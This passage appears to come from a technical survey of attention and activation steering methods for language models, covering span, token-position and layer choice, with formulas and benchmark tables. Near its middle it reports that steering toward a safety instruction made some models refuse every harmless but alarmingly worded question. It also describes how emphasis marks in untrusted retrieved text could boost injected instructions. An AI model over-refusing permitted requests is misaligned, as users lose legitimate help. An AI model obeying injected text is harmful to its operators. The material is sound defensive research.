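Stronger steering changes where a span's extra attention comes from. *Inherited Heads* (2026) measured this in an audio language model by adding a constant $B$ to the attention scores of one of six input segments. At $B = 2$, 82% of the attention the segment gained came from the other five segments, as intended. At $B = 5$, only 17% did, while 42% came from the prompt tokens and 41% from the attention sink, a token where heads place attention they do not use elsewhere. Accuracy had stopped improving by $B = 5$. PASTA's default strength corresponds to $B \approx 4.6$, so the same may happen in the heads it steers, though text models could behave differently.

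### Editing keys and values

PASTA, InstABoost and SpotLight all change attention scores or weights. FlashAttention and similar fast implementations save time and memory by never storing the full table of attention weights, so these three methods have to use slower code. Editing a token's key before attention is computed has a similar effect on the token's score and works with the fast code unchanged.

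Li and colleagues do this with SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification). They start from a passage in three settings: on its own, with a question it answers, and with an irrelevant question. In each head they record the keys of the answer tokens. Let $H$ hold the keys from the passage alone and $H^+$ those recorded with the relevant question, one row per token. A singular value decomposition of

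$$\Omega^+ = \frac{H^\top H^+}{n}$$

gives a set of directions, ordered by how strongly the two sets of keys vary together along them. The matrix $P^+$ projects a key onto the strongest of these directions. A second matrix, $P^-$, projects onto the weakest directions from the setting with the irrelevant question. SEKA then edits the key of each highlighted token,

$$k_j' = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j\right)$$

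where $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength. Unlike a constant bias, the resulting change in a token's score varies with the query, and it can even be negative when the query and the added vector point in opposing directions.

SEKA also replaces profiling with a filter that takes less compute. For each head, the filter measures the average distance between the keys recorded with the relevant question and the keys recorded with the irrelevant one. SEKA then edits only the heads where this distance exceeds a threshold, which are mostly in the middle and later layers. Qwen3 and other recent models share each key among several query heads, so the filter selects these shared key-value heads.

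The adaptive version, AdaSEKA, stores projections learned from four different datasets. For each prompt, it measures how well the last token's query aligns with the main directions of each projection and blends the projections accordingly. This reduces the tuning needed for a new task. The scores below are percentages from the comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Model and task | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
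|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, BiasBios | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, BiasBios | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Gemma3-4B, pronouns | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 | 93.8 |

The largest gains are on CounterFact and on the small Gemma model's pronoun task. On BiasBios, putting asterisks around the key sentence did about as well as SEKA on both models shown. Asterisks had lowered LLaMA-7B's average performance, but some newer models respond to them, so they are worth trying before any internal edit.

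SEKA's speed advantage is clearer. On Qwen3-8B, with prompts of about 4,400 tokens, SEKA raised the time per example from 0.55 to 0.58 seconds, while AdaSEKA raised it to 0.82 and PASTA to 1.58. For a batch of ten prompts, PASTA also raised peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes, while SEKA added almost nothing.

The head filter's contribution is less certain. On Qwen3-4B, the stricter pronoun score was 90.5 without steering, 93.3 with SEKA, 88.7 with random projections in the filtered heads, and 37.0 with random projections in every head. This shows that the filter limits the damage from a bad projection, but not how much it adds to a good one, because the comparison didn't include learned projections without the filter. On Qwen3-14B, however, random projections scored higher on CounterFact without the filter (95.3) than with it (86.3).

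*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in how SEKA learns its directions. A direction can be strong in $\Omega^+$ because it reflects the general structure of the text, and it is then equally strong with an irrelevant question. *PRISM-Δ* therefore decomposes the difference between the two matrices, $\Omega^+ - \Omega^-$. Suppose one direction has strength 10 with either question, and another has strength 3 with the relevant question and 1 with the irrelevant one. SEKA would rank the first direction higher. In the difference, their strengths are 0 and 2, so only the second remains.

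They also replace the cutoff for heads with a continuous weight, $\log(1 + e^{D - \delta})$, where $D$ is the distance between the keys and $\delta$ serves as the threshold. The weight changes slowly, from 0.55 for a head 0.3 below the threshold to 0.85 for one 0.3 above it. Li and colleagues searched for SEKA's threshold between 0 and 0.6, so if distances are on a similar scale here, the method steers nearly every head and gives the responsive ones only somewhat more weight.

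A variant of PRISM-Δ edits the highlighted tokens' values as well as their keys, changing both what the heads take from those tokens and how much attention the tokens get. On Gemma3-4B, it raised the pronoun score from 89.1 to 90.2, but on Gemma3-12B it lowered the CounterFact score from 98.9 to 93.4. Ge and colleagues report that one of their two variants matched or beat the best existing method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, but their main comparison leaves out AdaSEKA, which scored 93.8 on the Gemma3-4B pronoun task in tests by Li and colleagues.

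### Choosing heads to enforce an instruction hierarchy

Deployed models are supposed to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system message outranks the user's message when the two conflict. Enforcing this hierarchy means strengthening attention to the system message and weakening attention to the user's message. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chooses the attention heads that currently favor the user's message in such conflicts.

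Their method, V-Steer, uses direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's output directly raises or lowers the score of a given next token. V-Steer runs the prompt once and takes the token $y$ that the model ranks first for the start of its answer. For each head it then calculates how much a span $S$ contributes to that token's score,

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{j \in S} A_{T,j}\; r_y \cdot (W u_j)$$

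where $T$ is the last prompt position, $u_j$ is the value of token $j$, $W$ is the head's part of the output matrix, and $r_y$ is the unembedding vector for $y$. V-Steer selects the head if the user's span contributes more than the system's span by some margin. In the selected heads it multiplies the system span's values by 3.5 and the user span's values by 0.25. The edit happens once, before generation begins, and the model reuses the changed values for every later token.

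Scaling a token's value vector changes how much the token contributes to the head's output, much as scaling its attention weight would. But it involves no renormalization, so strengthening one span does not reduce the contribution of the rest of the prompt.

Zeng and colleagues tested pairs of incompatible instructions, such as a system message asking for English and a user message asking for French. In the simplest setting, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system message 6.8% of the time without steering and 83.5% with V-Steer. Across three models and several prompt styles, the models obeyed the system message 70% to 92% of the time with V-Steer. Adding a sentence to the system message insisting on its constraint never raised that rate above 32%. PASTA-style reweighting, including a version applied to the heads V-Steer chose, reached 58% to 79% and ran 2.4 times slower than normal generation.

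When Zeng and colleagues applied V-Steer to all heads of Llama 3.1 8B, obedience in the same setting was 83.9%, slightly higher than with the selected heads. Selecting heads did reduce how often the text collapsed into repetition, from 0.29% to 0.02% of outputs. The researchers describe this as a fourteenfold difference, but collapse was rare either way. For value edits of this kind, selecting heads is therefore a small improvement. It matters more for PASTA, whose strong reweighting did worse than no steering when applied to every head.

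### Other ways to rank heads

CodeSteer ranks heads by where they already look. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, wanted models to predict the behavior of obfuscated programs, which someone has made hard to read without changing what they do. For each program they calculate a relevance weight $p_j$ for every token. On a small calibration set, they measure how much of each head's attention falls on the relevant tokens as the model starts its answer. In a band of late layers, they then steer roughly the top quarter of heads in each layer, giving each token a new weight proportional to

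$$A_{t,j}\,(p_j + \varepsilon)^\beta$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. PASTA is the special case in which every token is either fully relevant or not relevant at all.

Obfuscation cut Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt accuracy on the HumanEval-X benchmark from 76.5% to 64.0%. CodeSteer raised it to 77.4%, while prompting the model to focus on the same tokens raised it to 73.0%. The gains varied by model and benchmark. On CruxEval-X, DeepSeek-6.7B recovered only 28% of the accuracy it had lost.

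*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) instead ranks heads by their effect on predictive uncertainty. For each head, the researchers set its output to zero, reran the model on 300 examples, and measured the absolute change in the model's uncertainty about the verdict. They then steered the heads that caused the largest changes. This measure suits their goal of explaining why a model is unsure, but a head can affect uncertainty for reasons unrelated to the chosen span.

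PASTA's profiling is the only one of these procedures that measures the result of the actual edit. Key distance, direct logit attribution, existing attention and the effect of deletion are indirect measures. They need less compute and can adapt quickly to a new task, but steering a head that scores high on any of them may not help. Ranking heads for an added vector raises similar questions, except that no span has to be chosen first.

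### Where the span comes from

The simplest way to choose a span is to have a person mark it. PASTA lets users put emphasis marks around any part of the prompt. This works only when someone reads each prompt and knows what matters, which rules out most automated uses.

When a template always puts the important text in the same place, nobody has to mark it by hand. Most of the benchmark results above depend on such templates, where the important text is, for example, the final instruction or the first sentence of a biography. Real prompts are less orderly. IFEval mixes instructions with the task, so Venkateswaran and Contractor first had another language model rewrite the prompts to separate the two. An application would need a similar step or a prompt format that keeps instructions separate from the task.

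When the prompt is code, program analysis can find the span to steer toward. CodeSteer builds a graph of how values and decisions flow through the program. It keeps the statements that both depend on the input and affect the output, along with the conditions that control them, so it drops a counter that never affects the result. No one has to judge which statements matter, but the analysis tools can fail. When Rong and colleagues moved to programs of 300 to 600 lines, their analyzer could process only 152 of 820.

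A language model can also choose which spans of its prompt to emphasize. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) describes AutoPASTA, a method that has the model pick out the key sentences of its context and then highlights them. The paper compares several versions of the method on question answering with Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42.6 |
| Key sentences repeated in the prompt | 42.1 |
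| Attention steered to the whole context | 54.9 |
| Attention steered to the key sentences | 58.1 |

Repeating the sentences did not help, so steering accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Highlighting the entire context produced 12.3 of the 15.5 points, and picking the right sentences added the other 3.2. Highlighting everything is a useful control for any method that selects spans, because without it the full gain would have seemed to come from the selection.

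Zeng and colleagues compared automatic extraction with exact matching of the constraint's text. Given one worked example, a language model extracted spans that performed nearly as well as the exact ones. Results varied more without an example. The choice of language model mattered less than whether it was given an example.

Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA), a method for code generation, adjusts the model's final token scores to strengthen the influence of chosen prompt text. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) fixes the text and the strength in advance, but proposes letting a language model or program analysis choose the text at each step. It also uses the benchmark's test cases to decide whether to activate SPA, which is impossible for tasks without tests. Outside code generation, SPA lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on BiasBios from 76.1% to 37.0% in the comparison by Li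 and colleagues.

### When the span is wrong

Marking the wrong span takes attention away from the right text. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the marked span and 30% to a sentence that contains the real answer. With PASTA's factor of 0.01, the sentence's share falls to 0.003/0.109, or less than 3%. With an InstABoost multiplier of 5, it falls only to 0.3/1.4, or about 21%. Weak steering is therefore much safer when the choice of span is seriously in doubt.

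Marking too broad a span is a common error, and its effect depends on what else the span contains. V-Steer normally marks only the words of the conflicting constraints, but Zeng and colleagues also tried marking the entire system and user messages. The table shows percent accuracy on IHEval, a broader benchmark of conflicting instructions.

| Model and task type | No steering | Constraints marked | Whole messages marked |
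|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule following | 17.8 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task execution | 9.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 15.2 | 39.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task execution | 38.1 | 45.5 | 15.4 |

Marking whole messages worked for rule following and improved safety on Llama, possibly because weakening the whole user message also weakens any attack inside it. In task execution, it erased the gain on Llama and made Qwen perform worse than it did without steering, probably because the user's message also contains the material the model needs for the task. The same broad marking lowered Llama's MMLU score from 66.1 to 57.6. Reducing the suppression, so that the values from the user's message kept 75% of their size instead of 25%, brought MMLU back to 64.2. Obedience to the system message in the simplest conflict test was then 60.6%, still far above 6.8%.

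Marking too much also causes problems in long documents. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worst when that passage is near the middle. Highlighting roughly passages 5 to 25 with SEKA raised accuracy there enough to remove this dip. Highlighting all 30 sometimes made the dip slightly worse, with most of the benefit going to passages near the beginning and end. The results also depended on how many heads were steered. On Qwen3-8B, steering about 41 to 48 key-value heads evened out accuracy across positions without a large loss at either end. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model, whether it highlighted the middle passages or all of them.

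Steering attention toward the right span does not always improve accuracy. CodeSteer identifies which statements matter, which helps when obfuscation adds misleading branches, and accuracy on such programs rose from 63.8% to 71.3%. It did not help when the obfuscation rewrote a single expression into an equivalent but more confusing form. Accuracy stayed at about 67% because the model was already attending to the right line but could not interpret it.

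Steering attention toward the correct span can still do harm on prompts where that span should have little influence. Venkateswaran and Contractor highlighted a system message that told models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "blow up" on social media. Raising SpotLight's target increased correct refusals, but the models also answered fewer of the harmless questions. Under PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them. A test set for a safety instruction therefore needs requests that the model should answer. V-Steer had a milder version of this problem. When the system and user messages agreed, it lowered Llama's IHEval score by 2.0 points on average, and by 7.5 and 8.6 points on the two safety tasks.

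None of these edits distinguishes legitimate instructions from malicious ones. Zeng and colleagues tested user messages containing two conflicting demands, one attributed to a chief executive and the other to an intern. When they strengthened the intern's demand, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the chief executive's fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of highlighting adversarial text to future work. If an application reads emphasis marks from the prompt, the same marks in a retrieved web page could strengthen the page's instructions. The application should therefore choose spans by the source of the text and ignore any marks inside untrusted material.

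## Choosing the token positions where an activation edit applies

Activation steering involves two choices of token position. The read position is the token at which researchers record the activations for the steering vector, and the write positions are the tokens to which they add the vector. These positions can differ. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) record the activations for each vector at a single token near the end of the prompt, then add the vector at every token.

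### Where to read the vector

In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so researchers usually read activations near the end of the prompt, where they can reflect the whole input. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) points out that diffusion language models process all positions together, so activations can also be read before the instruction.

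Several tokens can count as "near the end" of a prompt. In Llama 3.1, every chat prompt ends with a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared these four tokens on the 8-billion-parameter model, using 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and "topophiles", people who love a particular place. For each concept, they took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and prefixed half of them with a sentence that activates the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage. They derived the vector from the contrast between the two halves. The table shows the percentage of concepts that they could then steer successfully.

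| Read position | Moods | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 72.5 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 78.8 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 99.0 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 96.9 | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 39.9 |
| Attention-guided choice | 99.0 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 78.2 |

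For moods, steering at the opening marker succeeded about 73% of the time, and steering at the closing marker succeeded 99% of the time. For fears, the opening marker worked better, with 75% success compared with 10% for the closing marker. Someone who had tried only the closing marker might have concluded that the model can't be steered toward fears.

The method in the last row uses attention to choose the token separately in each layer. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the four candidates and $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ the attention from token $t$ to token $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. The rule picks

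$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\; \max_{p} \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

where the prefix is the sentence that activates the concept. A token that attends strongly to this sentence probably carries information from it. Some shortcut is necessary, because four candidates in each of 32 layers allow $4^{32}$ combinations, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. One weakness is that the rule takes the maximum over prompts, so a single unusual prompt can settle the choice.

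The attention rule averages 78.2%, compared with 49.3% for the closing marker, which an earlier study of the same concepts used throughout. But the opening marker alone reaches 61.3%, and picking the best fixed token for each class would average 73.5%, so researchers could get most of the gain by testing four tokens per class. The exception is the class of experts, where the attention rule reaches 78.6% and the best fixed token 54.7%. The attention rule also avoids the testing, since it needs only attention weights from prompts that the researchers have to run anyway.

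Davarmanesh and colleagues also used attention to the prefix as a training label. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but the usual method gives both prompts a label of 1. Replacing those labels with the measured attention raised the share of the 512 concepts that were steered successfully to more than 90%.

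### Where to add it, and how strongly

The usual write positions are all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, or all prompt and output tokens. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all four in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, while studying why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They read every vector at the last prompt token, so only the write position changed. For each position, they looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs began to break down into nonsense or heavy repetition.

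| Write position | Strength limit, Gemma 2B | Strength limit, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Position and strength have to be chosen together because the limit on strength depends on the position. A strength of 5 exceeds the limit when the edit covers every token, but it is only a tenth of Gemma's limit at the last prompt token. Gao and colleagues therefore gave each position its own range of strengths, divided into 25 steps. On Gemma, the steps are about 0.2 for all prompt tokens and about 2 for the last one.

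The number of edited tokens does not explain these limits by itself. The strength limit was the same for editing every output token, in outputs of up to 32 tokens, as for editing a single prompt token. One possible reason is that editing the output leaves the prompt's activations intact, so the model can still use them when generating later tokens. The limits are round numbers from short outputs, and a longer answer might break down at a lower strength. They are also multipliers for unnormalized vectors, so they do not carry over to methods that first scale each vector to length one.

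*One Token Can Be Enough* gives a formula for trading positions against strength within one attention head. Suppose one edit adds a vector $r$ with strength $\alpha$ at every token in a set $S$, and another adds it only at token $j$ in that set. If neither edit changes the attention weights, the head's output at position $t$ is the same when the single-token strength is

$$\alpha^* = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} A_{t,i}}{A_{t,j}}$$

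If the head gives 60% of its attention to $S$ and 5% to token $j$, editing $j$ alone requires 12 times the strength of editing all of $S$. In practice, $r$ also changes the attention scores, and the bound on the error grows with the size of that change. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, one token was edited instead of 128, and the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of the strengths tried. But the attention ratio differs between heads, so no single strength can match the longer edit in all of them. A perfect match may not be desirable anyway, since it could also reproduce the longer edit's side effects.

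### Steering a random share of the tokens

Between one token and all of them, the simplest rule is to flip a coin. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, use the edit

$$h'_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v$$

where $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, drawn afresh for each token. They combined ten sparse autoencoder features into the direction $v$ and used it to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness. Their baselines were steering every token, no steering, and a carefully tuned prompt.

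On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Steering emotions required more tokens, with 70% of them giving over 75% of the full effect. The difference between tasks was larger on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how automatic classifiers' scores for that model's outputs changed.

| $p$ | Tokens actually steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
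|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 49.2% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 70.6% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 added only 11% to the reduction in toxicity but more than doubled the gain in fear. Perplexity and repetition also rose with $p$ in the toxicity task. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ while steering every token and then kept it fixed, although in a separate test the best $\alpha$ rose as $p$ fell. Sparse steering might therefore do better than the table shows if $\alpha$ were tuned for it.

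A second version decides once per response, with probability $p$, whether to steer the first 32 or 64 tokens. It looks much weaker at the same $p$, but it also steers fewer tokens. With the 32-token window, steering 27.4% of tokens reduced toxicity by 0.230, compared with 0.193 for steering 28.7% of tokens at scattered positions. The scattered version did better when fewer tokens were steered, reducing toxicity by 0.122 at 10.8%, compared with 0.105 at 13.4% for the window.

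These results also depend on three corrections. Eshraghi and colleagues rescale each edited activation to its original length, cap its component along $v$, and penalize repeated tokens. In a test on Gemma, the corrections lowered perplexity from roughly 82 to 30, so using the coin flip without them would probably produce much less fluent text.

### Choosing tokens by their alignment

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which tokens are steered or whether a random choice works just as well. They fixed the share of steered tokens and changed only the gate, the rule that switches the edit on or off at each token. They designed two gates that use information about the text.

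Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) takes the dot product of each token's activation with the direction of the desired behavior. It steers tokens whose dot product falls below a threshold and leaves alone those already aligned with the behavior. The researchers tune the threshold on held-out prompts so that CFP steers the intended share of tokens.

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes recent tokens into account. It standardizes the same dot product to a score $\hat{s}_t$ and compares it with a goal $s^*$:

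$$e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t, \qquad \bar{e}_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the current shortfall and $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of past shortfalls. CLABS limits $p_t$ to between 0 and 1 and steers the token with that probability. The constant $p_0$ sets the overall share of steered tokens. With the researchers' settings, $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = \beta = 0.2$, the gate adds 0.52 to $p_0$ for a token that falls short by 0.5 if the running average before it was 0. If the average was 1, the gate adds 0.68, because the text has been off target for longer.

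Feedback of this kind can overshoot. In a simplified linear model, steering one token raises the next token's score by $g$, and a fraction $\phi$ of the current score carries over. CLABS is stable in this model if $g\kappa_p$ is at most $\phi$ and $g\kappa_i$ is below a second limit. With $\beta = 0.2$, that second limit is at least 9, so $\kappa_p$, which sets the reaction to the current token, is more likely to cause instability. The guarantee does not extend to the full, nonlinear model.

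The comparison covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with toxicity, fear and sadness as targets. The baselines included the coin flip and gates that steer where the model is uncertain about the next token. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, CFP and CLABS changed behavior two to three times as much as the random and uncertainty gates. The advantage shrank as the share grew, because all gates make nearly the same edits when almost every token is steered. The actual share stayed within 0.04 of the intended one for every gate, so steering more tokens does not explain the advantage of CFP and CLABS.

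They also degraded ordinary answers less. The next table covers Gemma with half the tokens steered. The win rate is the percentage of instructions for which GPT-5-mini picked the steered answer over the unsteered one, counting each tie as half a win.

| Gate | Win rate, less toxicity | Perplexity, less toxicity | Win rate, more fear | Perplexity, more fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.1 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 33.1 |
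| CFP | 57.1 | 24.5 | 46.9 | 27.1 |
| CLABS | 56.2 | 23.9 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| Every token steered | 43.2 | 41.2 | 38.4 | 48.6 |

Unsteered answers had a perplexity of 23.0. Better placement helped in both tasks, but adding fear still made answers worse than no steering.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the current token. In a shorter test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, a random gate reduced toxicity by 0.12, the running average alone by 0.15, the current shortfall alone by 0.21, and the full CLABS rule by 0.24. The last two differ by little more than the variation between runs. The coin flip achieved 0.237 on Gemma in the earlier paper, but the prompts and output length were different, so absolute scores from the two papers are not comparable.

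Neither gate is learned in the usual sense. Both reuse the steering direction, and Eshraghi and colleagues tune a single number to set the share of steered tokens. The experiment doesn't test a trained gate, but it is good evidence that an informed gate beats a random one when both steer the same share of tokens, especially when that share is small.

### Scaling the strength at each token

A gate that is either on or off only roughly approximates the effect of a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as activation steering whose strength varies from token to token, and proposes edits that imitate this pattern. Most earlier methods steer one position or use the same strength at every position.

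Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a gate that scales the strength according to whether the unwanted behavior is present. Let $T(h)$ be the activation after an ordinary edit and $g(h)$ the gate, a number between 0 and 1. Their method, DSAS, uses

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

For an added vector, where $T(h) = h + \alpha v$, this becomes $h + g(h)\,\alpha v$. The gate is a logistic regression, trained separately for each layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. No one has labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic, so the researchers train the gate on each sentence's average activation and then apply it to individual tokens.

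They compared DSAS with constant-strength steering and three other conditional methods. CAST either applies the edit or doesn't, depending on the similarity between activations and a reference direction. MERA scales the edit by the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation meant to leave ordinary inputs unchanged. The table lists the lowest toxicity (in percent) found for each method among settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%.

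| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Contrastive vector, constant strength | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Contrastive vector with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |

DSAS improved on the constant-strength vector in all three models. But this comparison doesn't match the total amount of steering or include a random gate, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens. Some of it could come from steering less overall, which allows a higher maximum strength.

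The researchers steered a model away from bananas, a stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With the constant-strength vector, the continuation turned into a discussion of computer code, but with DSAS it kept to the story even at twice the strength. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, DSAS removed the bananas, but the text drifted into file names and algebra. The gate protected the unrelated prompt but did not make the edit less disruptive where it applied. A gate that can't detect the behavior gives values near 0.5, so it steers everything at about half strength.

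*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rule that scales the edit without a separate gate. Let $\rho$ be the token's component along a steering direction of length one, and $m$ the boundary between misaligned and aligned activations. Tokens with $\rho$ below $m$ move along that direction by

$$2\alpha(m - \rho)$$

and the rest stay as they are. With $m = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a token at 1 moves by 3 and a token at 3.8 moves by 0.2, so both land on the boundary. With $\alpha = 1$ each would land as far beyond the boundary as it started below it.

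### Editing only the first few tokens

A prompt influences a whole answer even though it comes only at the beginning. *One Token Can Be Enough* tests whether a brief activation edit can do the same. Its method, called prefix steering, starts the edit at the last prompt token and stops it after one or a few tokens.

The theory behind it concerns one attention head in one layer, computing its output at one position, with all the other activations held fixed. Suppose someone appends an extra token to the prompt. Before normalization, the head gives the prompt's original last token weight $w_n$ and the extra token weight $w_p$, and their values are $u_n$ and $u_p$. The theorem shows that, under one condition, some vector added to the original last token produces exactly the same head output without the extra token. The edited token has to do the work of both, which means a weight and value of

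$$w' = w_n + w_p, \qquad u' = \frac{w_n u_n + w_p u_p}{w_n + w_p}$$

For example, if the weights are 2 and 1, the edited token needs a weight of 3 and a value of $(2u_n + u_p)/3$. The head's weighted average is then the same as with both tokens present.

A token's key and value both come from the same activation, so setting the value also changes the attention the token receives. An edit can still control both if some direction in activation space changes the attention score for the current query but leaves the value unchanged. One can then set the value first and use this direction to correct the attention weight. This condition is probably easy to meet. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each head compresses an activation of 4,096 numbers into a value of 128 numbers, so many directions leave the value unchanged.

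The vector depends on the query, so the match stays exact as the text continues only if the query changes in directions that do not affect the attention scores involved. For a head 128 numbers wide, this rules out only one or two directions, but queries in real text can still change in those directions. When they do, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. A second theorem extends the exact match to several prompt tokens and several edited tokens, with one shared vector and the same condition. Each extra token can restrict the query further, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B the errors tended to grow with the number of tokens.

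None of this proves that a brief edit can control a whole answer, because other heads and layers may need different vectors and the context changes as the model writes. The behavioral experiments therefore used ordinary difference-in-means vectors instead of the ones constructed in the proof. They covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, changing sentiment, changing politeness, putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text.

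Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering throughout, with less loss of accuracy on general tests. On OLMo 3 7B, steering more tokens made refusals only modestly more reliable and lowered accuracy further. Steering throughout still gave stronger control in some settings. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Models may tend to put mathematical answers in a box, which would make the plain-text instruction harder to follow.

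In the formatting tasks, the model reasoned before answering, and the edit still affected the answer long after steering had stopped. The experiments do not show whether the effect persisted in the model's internal state or through the text it had written. If it persisted through the text, it could fade when a later message changes the subject, so anyone using prefix steering in long conversations should test it there.

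## Choosing the layers

The standard way to choose a layer is to extract a steering vector at every layer, steer with each vector on held-out prompts, and keep the layer that works best. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, did this for 13 behaviors on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen 1.5 14B, which has 40. Each question had a wanted answer $y^+$ and an unwanted answer $y^-$. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded $\log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-)$ at each, and fitted a straight line against strength. The slope is the steerability. With the best single layer for each behavior, steerability averaged 1.26 on Llama, so raising the strength by 1 multiplied the odds of the wanted answer by about 3.5.

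This sweep takes 193 runs per question on a 32-layer model, counting the zero-strength run once because it is the same for every layer. That many runs is practical, and the sweep measures the effect of the actual edit.

### From one layer to several

Sweeps become impractical when the edit covers several layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 triples and 35,960 sets of four. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) still tested every triple on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. It used yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies. With 200 prompts, testing every triple took 992,000 runs for each trait, model and strength setting, compared with 6,400 for single layers.

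One shortcut is to take the three layers that work best individually. These were the best triple in only 10 of 24 cases, but the loss was modest. On prompts where the unsteered model gave the wanted answer a probability below 99%, the best triple raised that probability by an average of 26.0 percentage points on Llama, compared with 24.1 for the three individually best layers. On Aya, the gains were 16.6 and 14.6 points. Both selections used the test answers, so the comparison is fair, but all four gains are biased upward.

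### LayerNavigator

*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by scoring each layer without steering the model. The score combines the discriminability and consistency of the contrast pairs.

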